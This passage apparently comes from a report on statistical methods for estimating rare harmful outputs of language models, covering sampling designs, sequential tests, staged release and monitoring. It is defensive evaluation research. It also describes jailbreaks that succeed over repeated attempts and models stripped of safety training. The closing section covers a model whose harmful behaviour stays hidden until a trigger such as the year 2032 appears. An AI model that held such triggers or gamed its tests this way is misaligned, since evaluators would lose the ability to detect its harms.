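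With this score, the best method depends on the penalty for each kind of error. Recombination tends to overestimate rare rates, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent. Parulekar and Liu developed a less biased method, which did better in the one-layer and four-layer models when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. In a release decision, an overestimate risks a false alarm and an underestimate risks missing harmful behaviour, so an evaluator should decide how to weigh these errors before choosing a method.

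### When most failures share a cause

Importance sampling over prompts works well if failures concentrate on a few recognisable inputs. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each, then tested three fairly small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem.

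A single detail in the problem often accounted for most of a model's errors on a template. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86 percent of the failures on one template came from problems with one cup of water, which led the model to make a needless unit conversion. For gpt-oss-20b, 82 percent of the failures on another template involved the fraction 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81 percent of the failures on a third template involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

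An evaluator need not know such details in advance. Kim and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method, which proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with every value equally likely.
2. Keep the problems on which the model failed, and weight them to correct for the current sampling distribution.
3. Calculate how often each value occurs among the weighted failures.
4. Move the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, and repeat.

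After ten rounds, a value that occurs in 5 percent of problems but 82 percent of failures would appear in about 55 percent of the draws. The evaluator then mixes in some draws from the original distribution and uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

In the best case, Gemini on the template with the area of 35, this took 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision. But across the 17 combinations of model and template tested with the largest majority vote and the same settings, the median reduction was a factor of 4.6 and the second largest was 17. For Gemini on the same template, the reduction was only 6 percent when the vote was over 4 answers instead of 16. Voting concentrates the failures because it removes random errors and leaves those that the model makes consistently. Users normally get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that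 their method may work less well in that case.

These savings are also for very precise measurements, with standard errors of around 1 percent of the failure rate. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, plain sampling needs about 33 million runs for that precision, but only about 10,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The cross-entropy method doesn't make the first failure any easier to find, because it doesn't change the sampling distribution until a failure occurs. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 and each of the ten rounds has 10,000 problems, there is a 37 percent chance that the search will find no failures.

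The main assumption is that most failures share a few values that can be adjusted one at a time. An evaluator can check this by seeing how unevenly the values are distributed among the failures. When Gemini's failures on one template were spread out, the method saved nothing. To check the confidence intervals, Kim and colleagues repeated each evaluation 100 times and compared the results with a billion simulated plain draws. They reported only settings in which the intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. An evaluator who does not know the true rate could not select settings this way. The result concerns a synthetic distribution of mathematics problems, and the failure rates were mostly 1 in 10,000 or higher, above the 1 in 100,000 in the title.

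### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Some failures come from chance in the model's word choices rather than from unusual prompts. For these, the evaluator can keep the prompt fixed and sample outputs from a less safe version of the model. The evaluator then weights each output by the probability that the tested model would write it, divided by the probability that the less safe version would. An evaluator with access to the model's parameters can calculate both probabilities.

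*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests this approach on five small open models and 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With plain sampling of 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For the safest model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Unlike the mathematics errors, these failures were spread over many prompts, though at very different rates.

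The experimenters made each model less safe by altering its activations while it ran. They tuned the alteration on a tenth of the requests, because a model altered too much produces harmful outputs that the original would almost never write. With 1,000 outputs per request, the weighted estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 outputs of the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly. It could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs, whereas 500 outputs from the original would include no harmful ones 95 percent of the time.

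The comparison left out requests on which plain sampling had found no harm, so it offers little evidence about rates much below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. These estimates depend on the less safe version failing in all the ways the original does. An evaluator can test this on requests with higher rates, where plain sampling is practical, but the original may fail in different ways on other requests.

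Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. When another model rewrote the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. The rate for one request to Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. The experimenters used 30 percent of 7,725 rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst rate among the other 70 percent. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same requests would have appeared in both groups, and real users' wordings would be less predictable.

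Long outputs make weights unstable, because the weight of an output is a product of one ratio per token. If the less safe version makes each token 5 percent more likely than the original does, the weight of a 200-token output shrinks by a factor of about 17,000. Yang and colleagues address this by training the less safe version both to produce the rare event more often and to keep the weights stable. Their training doesn't require examples of the event, only a score that rises as outputs get closer to it.

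They tested the method on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, always with a fixed prompt. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, the presence of particular tokens in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even when training is counted. With 128 outputs per estimate from GPT-2, 95 percent of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is good for such rare events, but it is wider than the fivefold gap between the developer's acceptable and unacceptable rates. Serious harms are also harder to define than the presence of a token, and the method needs a score that guides sampling towards every important way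 of causing them.

### Breaking a rare event into commoner ones

Subset simulation approaches a rare event through a series of milder ones. If every event in the series includes the next, the probability of the last event, F_m, is a product:

P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_(m−1))

A probability of 1 in 10,000 can be the product of four probabilities of 1 in 10, and each of those is easy to measure. RARETRAP, the method introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses this idea to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive responses. In one experiment, the rare event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

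1. The experimenters sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to those 100 prompts and kept a changed prompt only if its response still reached 878 tokens. Once they had 1,000 again, the longest tenth of the responses had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth then reached 8,118.
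4. In the last set of 1,000, about 335 responses reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about one such response in that many runs. The estimate would be as precise as one from about 100,000 plain runs if the prompts in each set were independent, but it is less precise because many of them descend from the same few ancestors.

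The method needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models, but it requires a measure of severity that rises gradually. Length is ideal, but a model that goes straight from a polite refusal to a complete set of dangerous instructions would give the method no intermediate responses to work with. The method can also miss failures unlike anything in the first 1,000 prompts, since every later prompt is a modification of an earlier one. Yang and colleagues saw this weakness in a related method that modifies outputs step by step, which found no instances of events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

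The experimenters checked RARETRAP against plain sampling in four settings, with five repetitions each, and its average estimates fell within the plain sample's confidence intervals. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. Of the 40 estimates for models with public weights, 16 didn't need the chain of events, because at least a tenth of the first 200 responses already qualified.

The experimenters generated 40-token prompts at random from a small model's vocabulary, and changing that model altered some estimates more than fiftyfold. Claude's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* therefore presents its figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

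A similar idea works within a single response. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but regularly shift the remaining budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This avoids building a less safe version of the model. The evaluator still has to recognise which beginnings are likely to lead to the event, and may undersample failures that begin with harmless-looking text.

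### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues do not search for failures. They measure h(x) for a modest number of prompts and forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called Gumbel, for which the highest probability among n prompts, Q(n), follows

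−log Q(n) = C · n^(−c)

The constants C and c are estimated from the ten prompts with the highest values. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 1 in 2,400.

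The forecast is very sensitive to small differences in the data. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 26 times as high, at about 1 in 90.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. As a stand-in for harm, they used the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

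| Quantity forecast | Average error, worst ten prompts | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of any harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve. The average errors are large because some of the probabilities were extremely small, but an error at 10⁻³⁰ hardly matters in practice.

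In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, but so few answers per prompt can reveal only fairly common failures. In another test, they forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation had made the bad answer more likely than not.

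Extrapolation relies on the trend among the worst ten prompts continuing. An evaluator can check this by forecasting the worst result in the full evaluation set from a small part of it. This check can't reveal a kind of prompt that is too rare to be in the set and much more dangerous than the trend implies. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and expect the method to extend to billions of queries. From 1,000 prompts, that would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude or more. They also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same synthetic distribution, so their results do not cover users who change their behaviour after release.

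### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker may also try the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in N attempts. Each request has its own probability of success per attempt, θ, and the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts, then for large n and N

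S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)ᵃ

The exponent a, one of the two parameters, is small when many requests have a tiny chance of success. Those requests typically need many more attempts before they succeed. With a = 0.3, a success rate of 60 percent after 100 attempts would rise to 80 percent after 1,000 and 90 percent after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, and 9 of its 12 forecasts were too low.

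This result is good, but the forecasts cover only a tenfold increase in attempts, and the true success rates after 1,000 attempts were all above 70 percent. The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, so the forecast is too high if some can never succeed. An evaluator can check whether the distribution fits by comparing the fitted curve with the success rates of individual requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case in which no single beta distribution could describe all the requests, because some succeeded on nearly every attempt while many others rarely or never did.

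An evaluator who has a less safe version of a model can also extrapolate by blending the two. At each word, the blend combines the probabilities from both models, with a share w for the original. The evaluator measures the rate of harmful behaviour at low values of w, where harm is common, and plots the logarithm of the rate against w. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it to w = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's rate.

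Extrapolation can give the wrong rate even when the line is straight. Suppose that a single choice decides whether a response is harmful, and that the less safe version makes the harmful choice half of the time and the original once in 10 million times. If the blend averages the logarithms of the probabilities, the odds of harm are 10^(−7w), where w is the original's weight in the blend. A half-and-half blend then fails about once in 3,200 runs, and extrapolating the line gives the correct rate of 1 in 10 million. Now add a second kind of failure, which both versions produce 2 times in a million. The first kind is so much more common in the blends that it hides the second. The line still gives 1 in 10 million, but the original's true rate is 21 times as high. The evaluator can check the method on prompts for which the original fails often enough to measure, but this helps only if rarer failures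 arise in the same way.

### How far the checks reach

| Source | Range over which it was checked | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Rates down to 1 in a billion | Random strings given to very small models |
| Kim and colleagues | Rates down to roughly 1 in 10,000 | Mathematics problems made from templates |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Rates down to roughly 1 in 10,000 | One harmful request at a time |
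| Yang and colleagues | Rates down to 1 in a billion | One prompt at a time, with simple events |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Four comparisons with plain sampling | Random strings of tokens |
| Jones and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 times as many prompts | Prompts written by a model |
| Feng and colleagues | Ten times as many attempts | 159 harmful requests under attack |

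None of these results measures how often a model behaves harmfully in real use. The lowest verified rates are for events that researchers chose because they were easy to verify, such as a particular token in the output of a small model. For dangerous answers, researchers verified rates only down to about 1 in 10,000, which a developer could also measure by plain sampling at moderate cost.

A developer could get closer to real use by taking a random sample of real conversations, estimating h(x) for each with a less safe version of the model, and averaging the results. With 10,000 conversations and 500 outputs for each, this would take 5 million runs. The method would work well if the harm came from small chances of failure spread over many conversations. But if the harm came from 1 conversation in 100,000, about 90 percent of samples of this size would include none of those conversations,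 and generating more outputs from the sampled conversations would not help.

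## What is gained by testing in stages, before and after release?

Most designs described so far fix the number of runs before testing starts. An evaluator who checks the results during testing can often stop much sooner, or can move the remaining runs to the prompts that look suspicious. Testing can also continue after release, when every user request is in effect another run.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

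The standard method for stopping early is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It tracks the likelihood ratio as the runs come in. With a false-alarm probability α and a miss probability β, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a harmful output, multiply the ratio by p1/p0. After a harmless one, multiply it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0).
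3. Fail the model if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and pass it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise, do another run.

With both error rates set at 5 percent, the two thresholds are 19 and 1/19. The test fails a model only when the results are at least 19 times as probable under p1 as under p0, so it fails an acceptable model at most a nineteenth as often as an unacceptable one. If it fails an unacceptable model 95 percent of the time, it fails an acceptable one at most 5 percent of the time.

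When the test compares rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, each harmful output doubles the likelihood ratio and each harmless one lowers it by about 1 part in 10,000. A model with no harmful outputs passes after about 29,400 runs, and each harmful output adds about 6,900 runs to that total. A model fails if it produces five harmful outputs in the first 5,200 runs.

The average length of the test can be calculated from the logarithm of the ratio. An acceptable model passes 95 percent of the time, so the logarithm ends on average at 0.95 × (−2.94) + 0.05 × 2.94, or −2.65. Each run of such a model lowers the logarithm by 0.0000307 on average, so the test takes an average of about 86,000 runs. An unacceptable model raises it by an average of 0.0000386 per run, so the test takes about 69,000 runs on average. The fixed design needed 158,000. For the developer's rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000, the averages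 are about 11,000 and 7,000 runs, compared with 18,300 for the fixed design. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) notes that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error probabilities has a lower average at either rate.

The test is less efficient when the true rate lies inside the separation gap. At about 1.44 in 10,000, the ratio's upward and downward movements balance, so it does not tend toward either verdict. The test then takes about 125,000 runs on average, but roughly a quarter of tests run past 158,000 and one in a hundred needs nearly 500,000. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, found the same pattern in exact calculations for rates of 5 and 15 percent. At the least favourable rate, Wald's test averaged 72 observations against 93 for a fixed design, but 1 percent of tests took about 269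 or more. With error probabilities of 0.1 percent, even the average was worse, at 388 against 322. These long tests achieve very little, because at such a rate the two verdicts are almost equally likely.

Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore looked for the test whose highest average number of observations, over all true rates, is as low as possible. In the example of 5 and 15 percent, Novikov and colleagues calculated that this test averages at most 65 observations and never takes more than 182. Gary Lorden's simpler approximation, described in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), compares each of the two rates with one in between. For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, the rate in between could be 1.44 in 10,000. The evaluator would fail the model once the results are 20 times as probable at 1.44 as at 1, and pass it once they are 20 times as probable at 1.44 as at 2. The test must end by about 348,000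 runs.

The choice of thresholds can matter as much as the choice of test. For rates of 30 and 50 percent, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports that the highest average number of observations was 56.9 for Wald's test with thresholds of 19 and 1/19. Adjusting the thresholds to give exactly 5 percent errors reduced this to 50.8, and using a Kiefer–Weiss test instead reduced it to 45.2.

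Early stopping works only if the prompts are run in random order. An evaluator who finishes one category before starting the next would be judging the whole model by the first category. Evaluators usually run many prompts in parallel, but checking the ratio only every 5,000 runs delays the decision by at most 5,000 runs. The observed rate at an early stop is a poor estimate of the true rate. Five harmful outputs in 5,200 runs is a rate of 9.6 in 10,000, but the test may have stopped there because several failures happened to come close together.

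### Tests that allow any number of looks

Wald's test requires the evaluator to follow its stopping rule. In practice, people check results when they arrive, extend an evaluation that looks inconclusive, or stop when the budget runs out. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, starts from the problem that ordinary confidence intervals can become invalid if the evaluator keeps updating them and using them to decide when to stop. With roughly normal data, if the evaluator applies a two-sided test at the 5 percent level at ten equally spaced points and acts on any significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent.

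A developer can easily make the opposite error by restarting the count of clean runs after each failure, which lets any model that sometimes behaves well pass eventually. If the developer requires 6,000 clean runs in a row, a model with a harmful rate of 5 in 10,000 will pass after about 38,000 runs on average.

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the evaluator looks and for whatever reason the evaluator stops. The usual explanation is a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes it on the model being unacceptable. After each run, the gambler's wealth changes by the same factors as Wald's ratio. If the harmful rate is exactly p0, the average factor is

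p0 · (p1/p0) + (1 − p0) · (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = p1 + (1 − p1) = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and at any lower rate it loses money on average. If the wealth had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped at 20 would finish with more on average than the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville's inequality is the general result that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process.

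An evaluator can therefore fail a model whenever the ratio reaches 20. At a harmful rate of 2 in 10,000, this takes a little over 80,000 runs on average, so being free to check the results at any time requires few extra runs. This rule can only fail a model. To pass one, the evaluator needs a second bet in the opposite direction or a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95 percent probability of all containing the true rate.

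An evaluator who doesn't know which unacceptable rate to bet on can split the stake. Putting half on 2 in 10,000 and half on 5 in 10,000 at worst halves the wealth, which adds about 18,000 runs if the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The evaluator can also choose later prompts based on earlier results, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes to control false alarms when this happens. But an evaluator who moves towards prompts that have already failed is no longer sampling ordinary traffic, and must weight the results, as in importance sampling, to draw conclusions about the rate in ordinary traffic.

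*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an anytime-valid test for models that may have changed since their last full evaluation. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a program scores both outputs between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, determines the bets on how the two models' scores will differ. The auditor reports a change when the wealth accumulated from these bets reaches 20.

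To try it out, they took three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and removed their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. They compared every version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts and a program that scores toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original with itself, in 24 tests of up to 4,000 prompts, fewer than 5 percent raised a false alarm.

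They also ran an ordinary test after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 tests for two of the models and none for the third, while their new test gave one false alarm for one model and none for the other two. These counts are too small to show which test gives fewer false alarms, so the case for the new test rests on Ville's inequality.

The auditor can also set a tolerance, which works like an acceptable rate. The method then reduces the payoff of every bet enough that differences within the tolerance can't build up wealth. A tolerance is useful because routine training can change a model's behaviour. Llama 3 became more toxic after training on ordinary tasks, and one of the resulting versions was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less often.

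A few hundred prompts were often enough because these changes were broad. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. A new harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs would not appear in 82 percent of tests with 2,000 prompts.

### Running the flagged prompts again

In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, the judge flagged 0.2 percent of ordinary outputs and 6 percent of the outputs on 20 affected prompts. Running every prompt 50 times took 500,000 runs, nearly all of them on prompts with nothing wrong. Suppose the evaluator instead runs each prompt 10 times, then runs each prompt with at least one flag 100 more times. About 198 ordinary prompts and 9 of the 20 affected ones would get the extra runs, for a total of about 121,000 runs.

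In the second pass, an affected prompt gets 6 flags on average and an ordinary one gets 0.2. With a cut-off of four flags, about 8 of the 9 affected prompts reach it, and there is a 1 percent chance that even one ordinary prompt does. With the same cut-off, the single-stage design uses four times as many runs and finds about 7 affected prompts. If the evaluator spread the 121,000 runs evenly, each prompt would get 12 runs, and counting the prompts with two or more flags would detect the problem only about half the time.

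The evaluator should count only the new flags from the second pass. Every prompt that reaches the second pass was flagged at least once in ten earlier runs, so even ordinary prompts appear to have a flag rate of at least 10 percent in those runs.

| Repeats in first pass | Prompts run again | Total runs | Affected prompts kept | Affected prompts with four or more new flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
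| 5 | 105 | 60,000 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 207 | 121,000 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 406 | 241,000 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 970 | 597,000 | 19.1 | 16.4 |

Even the design with the fewest runs in the table finds at least one affected prompt more than 99 percent of the time, which is enough to delay a release. Finding nearly all the affected prompts takes many more runs, because an affected prompt can easily go 10 runs without a flag. A single stage of 100 repeats per prompt would find about 17 of the 20 in a million runs, so a second pass saves less than half of the runs needed to find that many.

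The theory of adaptive sensing explains why following up works. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) studies a procedure for normally distributed scores in which the experimenter measures every item crudely, drops those with scores below zero, and divides a somewhat smaller budget among the rest. Each round removes about half of the ordinary items but few of the real signals, so the remaining items get increasingly precise measurements. With this adaptation, a constant shift is enough to detect a small number of signals among m items, however large m is, whereas the shift needed without it grows like √(log m).

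That constant is not small. The theorem of Haupt and colleagues requires a shift of about 3.5 standard deviations or more, while 40 bad prompts among 10,000 should be detectable without adaptation at around 2.5. The potential gain is nevertheless large. Castro (2012), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, proved that if s items have signals and the budget allows one standard measurement per item, the shift must be at least

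√[(2/s) · log(1/(2δ))]

where δ is the permitted sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities. For 40 bad prompts and a sum of 10 percent, this is 0.28, compared with 1.36 at the ordinary detection boundary. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, because the evaluator has to find only one bad prompt. A random 250 of the 10,000 prompts contain one on average, and the same budget would allow 40 times as many runs on each, which makes the shift about six times as large.

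Finding every bad prompt is harder. *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery* (Malloy and Nowak, 2012) showed that this takes more than log(s)/D measurements per item on average, where s is the number of signals and D is the average evidence that one measurement of an ordinary item gives against its being a signal. In the example, D is only 0.053, because a single run without a flag is weak evidence that a prompt is unaffected. With 20 affected prompts, the formula gives 57 runs per prompt, or 570,000 in total, which is close to the last row of the table.

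Malloy and Nowak describe a similar procedure in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Researchers measure the energy from a star at one frequency up to five times and move on as soon as a measurement falls below a threshold. A human operator examines the signal only if all five exceed it.

People also need to check the results at the end because more runs won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as flagging a harmless explanation of how vaccines work. After the second pass, they need to read only a few outputs from each of the eight or so remaining prompts. They could also skip the second pass and read the roughly 210 outputs that the judge flagged in the first, about 12 of which come from affected prompts.

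Reading flagged outputs does not reveal harm that the judge missed. If people read 300 unflagged outputs and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of missed harm. Lowering that bound to the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 would require reading about 30,000 unflagged outputs and finding no harm.

### Release as further sampling

A developer can first release a model to a small random share of users, and expand access if little goes wrong. This gives the developer more runs on prompts from real use. By the rule of three, a stage large enough to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harm at least once will cause about three harmful events on average. A rarer harm takes more traffic to find, but the average is about three whether the harm occurs once in 10,000 requests or once in 10 million.

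A developer who notices the first event and withdraws the model at once suffers only that one. One who reviews the logs at the end of the stage suffers them all. Both costs rise if monitoring misses some events:

| Share of events noticed | Average events in a stage with a 95% chance of noticing one | Average events up to the first one noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 30 | 10 |
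| 1% | 300 | 100 |

Harmful events continue while a problem is being investigated. At 10 million requests a day, a harm that occurs once in a million requests happens about 10 times a day, so about 30 more events occur during a three-day investigation.

If some harm is acceptable, the developer has to measure its rate instead of waiting for one harmful output. To distinguish an acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 from an unacceptable rate of 2 in 10,000, Wald's test requires about 9 harmful outputs on average if the model is acceptable and 14 if it is not. These numbers depend only on the ratio of the two rates, so distinguishing 1 in a million from 2 in a million takes a hundred times as many requests but the same number of harmful outputs.

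A developer can also use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After N clean requests, the upper bound on the harmful rate is 3/N, so the next N requests should cause no more than about three harmful events on average. A developer who starts with 10,000 clean runs and doubles the total at each stage passes a billion requests after 17 stages. Checking the bound at every stage does not weaken it, provided the developer stops at the first event and doesn't restart the count. The bound applies to later traffic only if the early runs come from the same distribution.

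Monitoring that continues for months needs an anytime-valid test that is restarted regularly. While a model behaves acceptably, the wealth in the bet shrinks towards zero. If an update doubled the harmful rate after a million requests at 1 in 10,000, the test would need about 870,000 more requests to raise an alarm. The developer could instead start a new test each month and divide the yearly false-alarm allowance of 5 percent by twelve. Each test would then raise an alarm when its wealth reached 240 times its starting value, and would detect a doubling after about 150,000 requests. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends anytime-valid methods for systems whose true outcomes are known late, and notes that nobody has yet applied them to the evidence used in governance.

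In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts of model behaviour against the measurements OpenAI already makes after release. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. OpenAI does not expect the forecasting method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

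Such forecasts can help a developer choose the size of the first stage. If the forecast is 2 cases per 100,000 requests, a stage of 50,000 should produce one case. However, the actual rate of browser tool misuse was about 20 times the forecast, and an error of that size here would mean 20 cases. The developer should therefore choose a stage small enough that 20 times the forecast number of cases would be tolerable.

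A company's own staff can also serve as an early stage. OpenAI simulated the internal release of GPT-5.5 coding agents using 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with GPT-5.4 agents. Another model imitated the tools, so the new agents could not damage real systems. In the simulation, the new agents misbehaved more than their predecessors in most categories. Outside auditors can run a less accurate version with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public set of conversations, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. But without access to real traffic, auditors cannot check their forecasts after release.

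Monitoring may also stop some harm before it is complete. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises E-valuator, a method that scores an unfinished response after each step and raises an alarm when an e-process crosses a threshold of 1/α. This threshold can be stricter than necessary for short responses. Developers can calibrate a lower one on past data, but then the guarantee holds only with high probability.

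### Harms that cannot be undone

It is reasonable to let about three events happen before learning about a harm if the developer can put it right. For example, little is lost if a model misdescribes its web searches a few times before the developer corrects the behaviour. Waiting is not acceptable when the harm is an attack that kills thousands of people, because even the first event would be a catastrophe.

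Making the first stage smaller does not solve this. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe during the first stage. If the model is as dangerous as the developer fears, the stage must be small enough that the expected number of catastrophes is at most about 0.001, so there is at least a 99.9 percent chance that none occurs. Seeing no catastrophe then multiplies the odds that the model is that dangerous by about 0.999, which is almost no evidence of safety.

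Staged release also relies on being able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once a developer has published its weights. And the early users must resemble the later ones. A trial with trusted companies gives little information about attackers, and even if the early users are a random sample, a capable attacker among them may wait until access is wider.

A developer can watch for more frequent warning signs, such as serious attempts at misuse that a safeguard stopped, and can tolerate seeing three of them. But to estimate the rate of catastrophes from the rate of these attempts, the developer must know how often one would get past the safeguard and succeed, and a stage with no catastrophes provides almost no data on that.

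## When would no number of tests be enough?

Suppose a model behaves well until something in a prompt shows that the year is 2032 or later, and then gives harmful answers. If none of the developer's test prompts contains such a sign, this model and a safe one will respond to every test in the same way. Any set of results is equally probable for both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the developer does 10,000 runs or 10 billion. The total variation distance between the two distributions of results is zero, so no rule for telling the models apart can do better than one that ignores the data.

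A small gap is a different problem, although a clean result looks the same in both cases. It takes about 1.1 billion runs to tell a harmful rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1.01 in 10,000, but each run carries a little information, so enough of them will separate the two models. If two models behave identically on the test prompts, each run carries none. The evaluator then needs different prompts or a different kind of evidence. (Uncertainty about the judge's false flags can also make two models indistinguishable at any N, but checking the judge solves that.)

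The harmful rate p depends on the distribution of prompts, and users will send different prompts from those in the tests. Even if the tests correctly measured a rate of zero on their own prompts, the rate on users' prompts may be higher.

### Triggers that are rare in testing

The trigger mass of a distribution is the probability that a prompt drawn from it meets the condition under which the model misbehaves. This probability is t in testing and d in deployment. The two can differ without any deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip, so t is small and d is close to 1.

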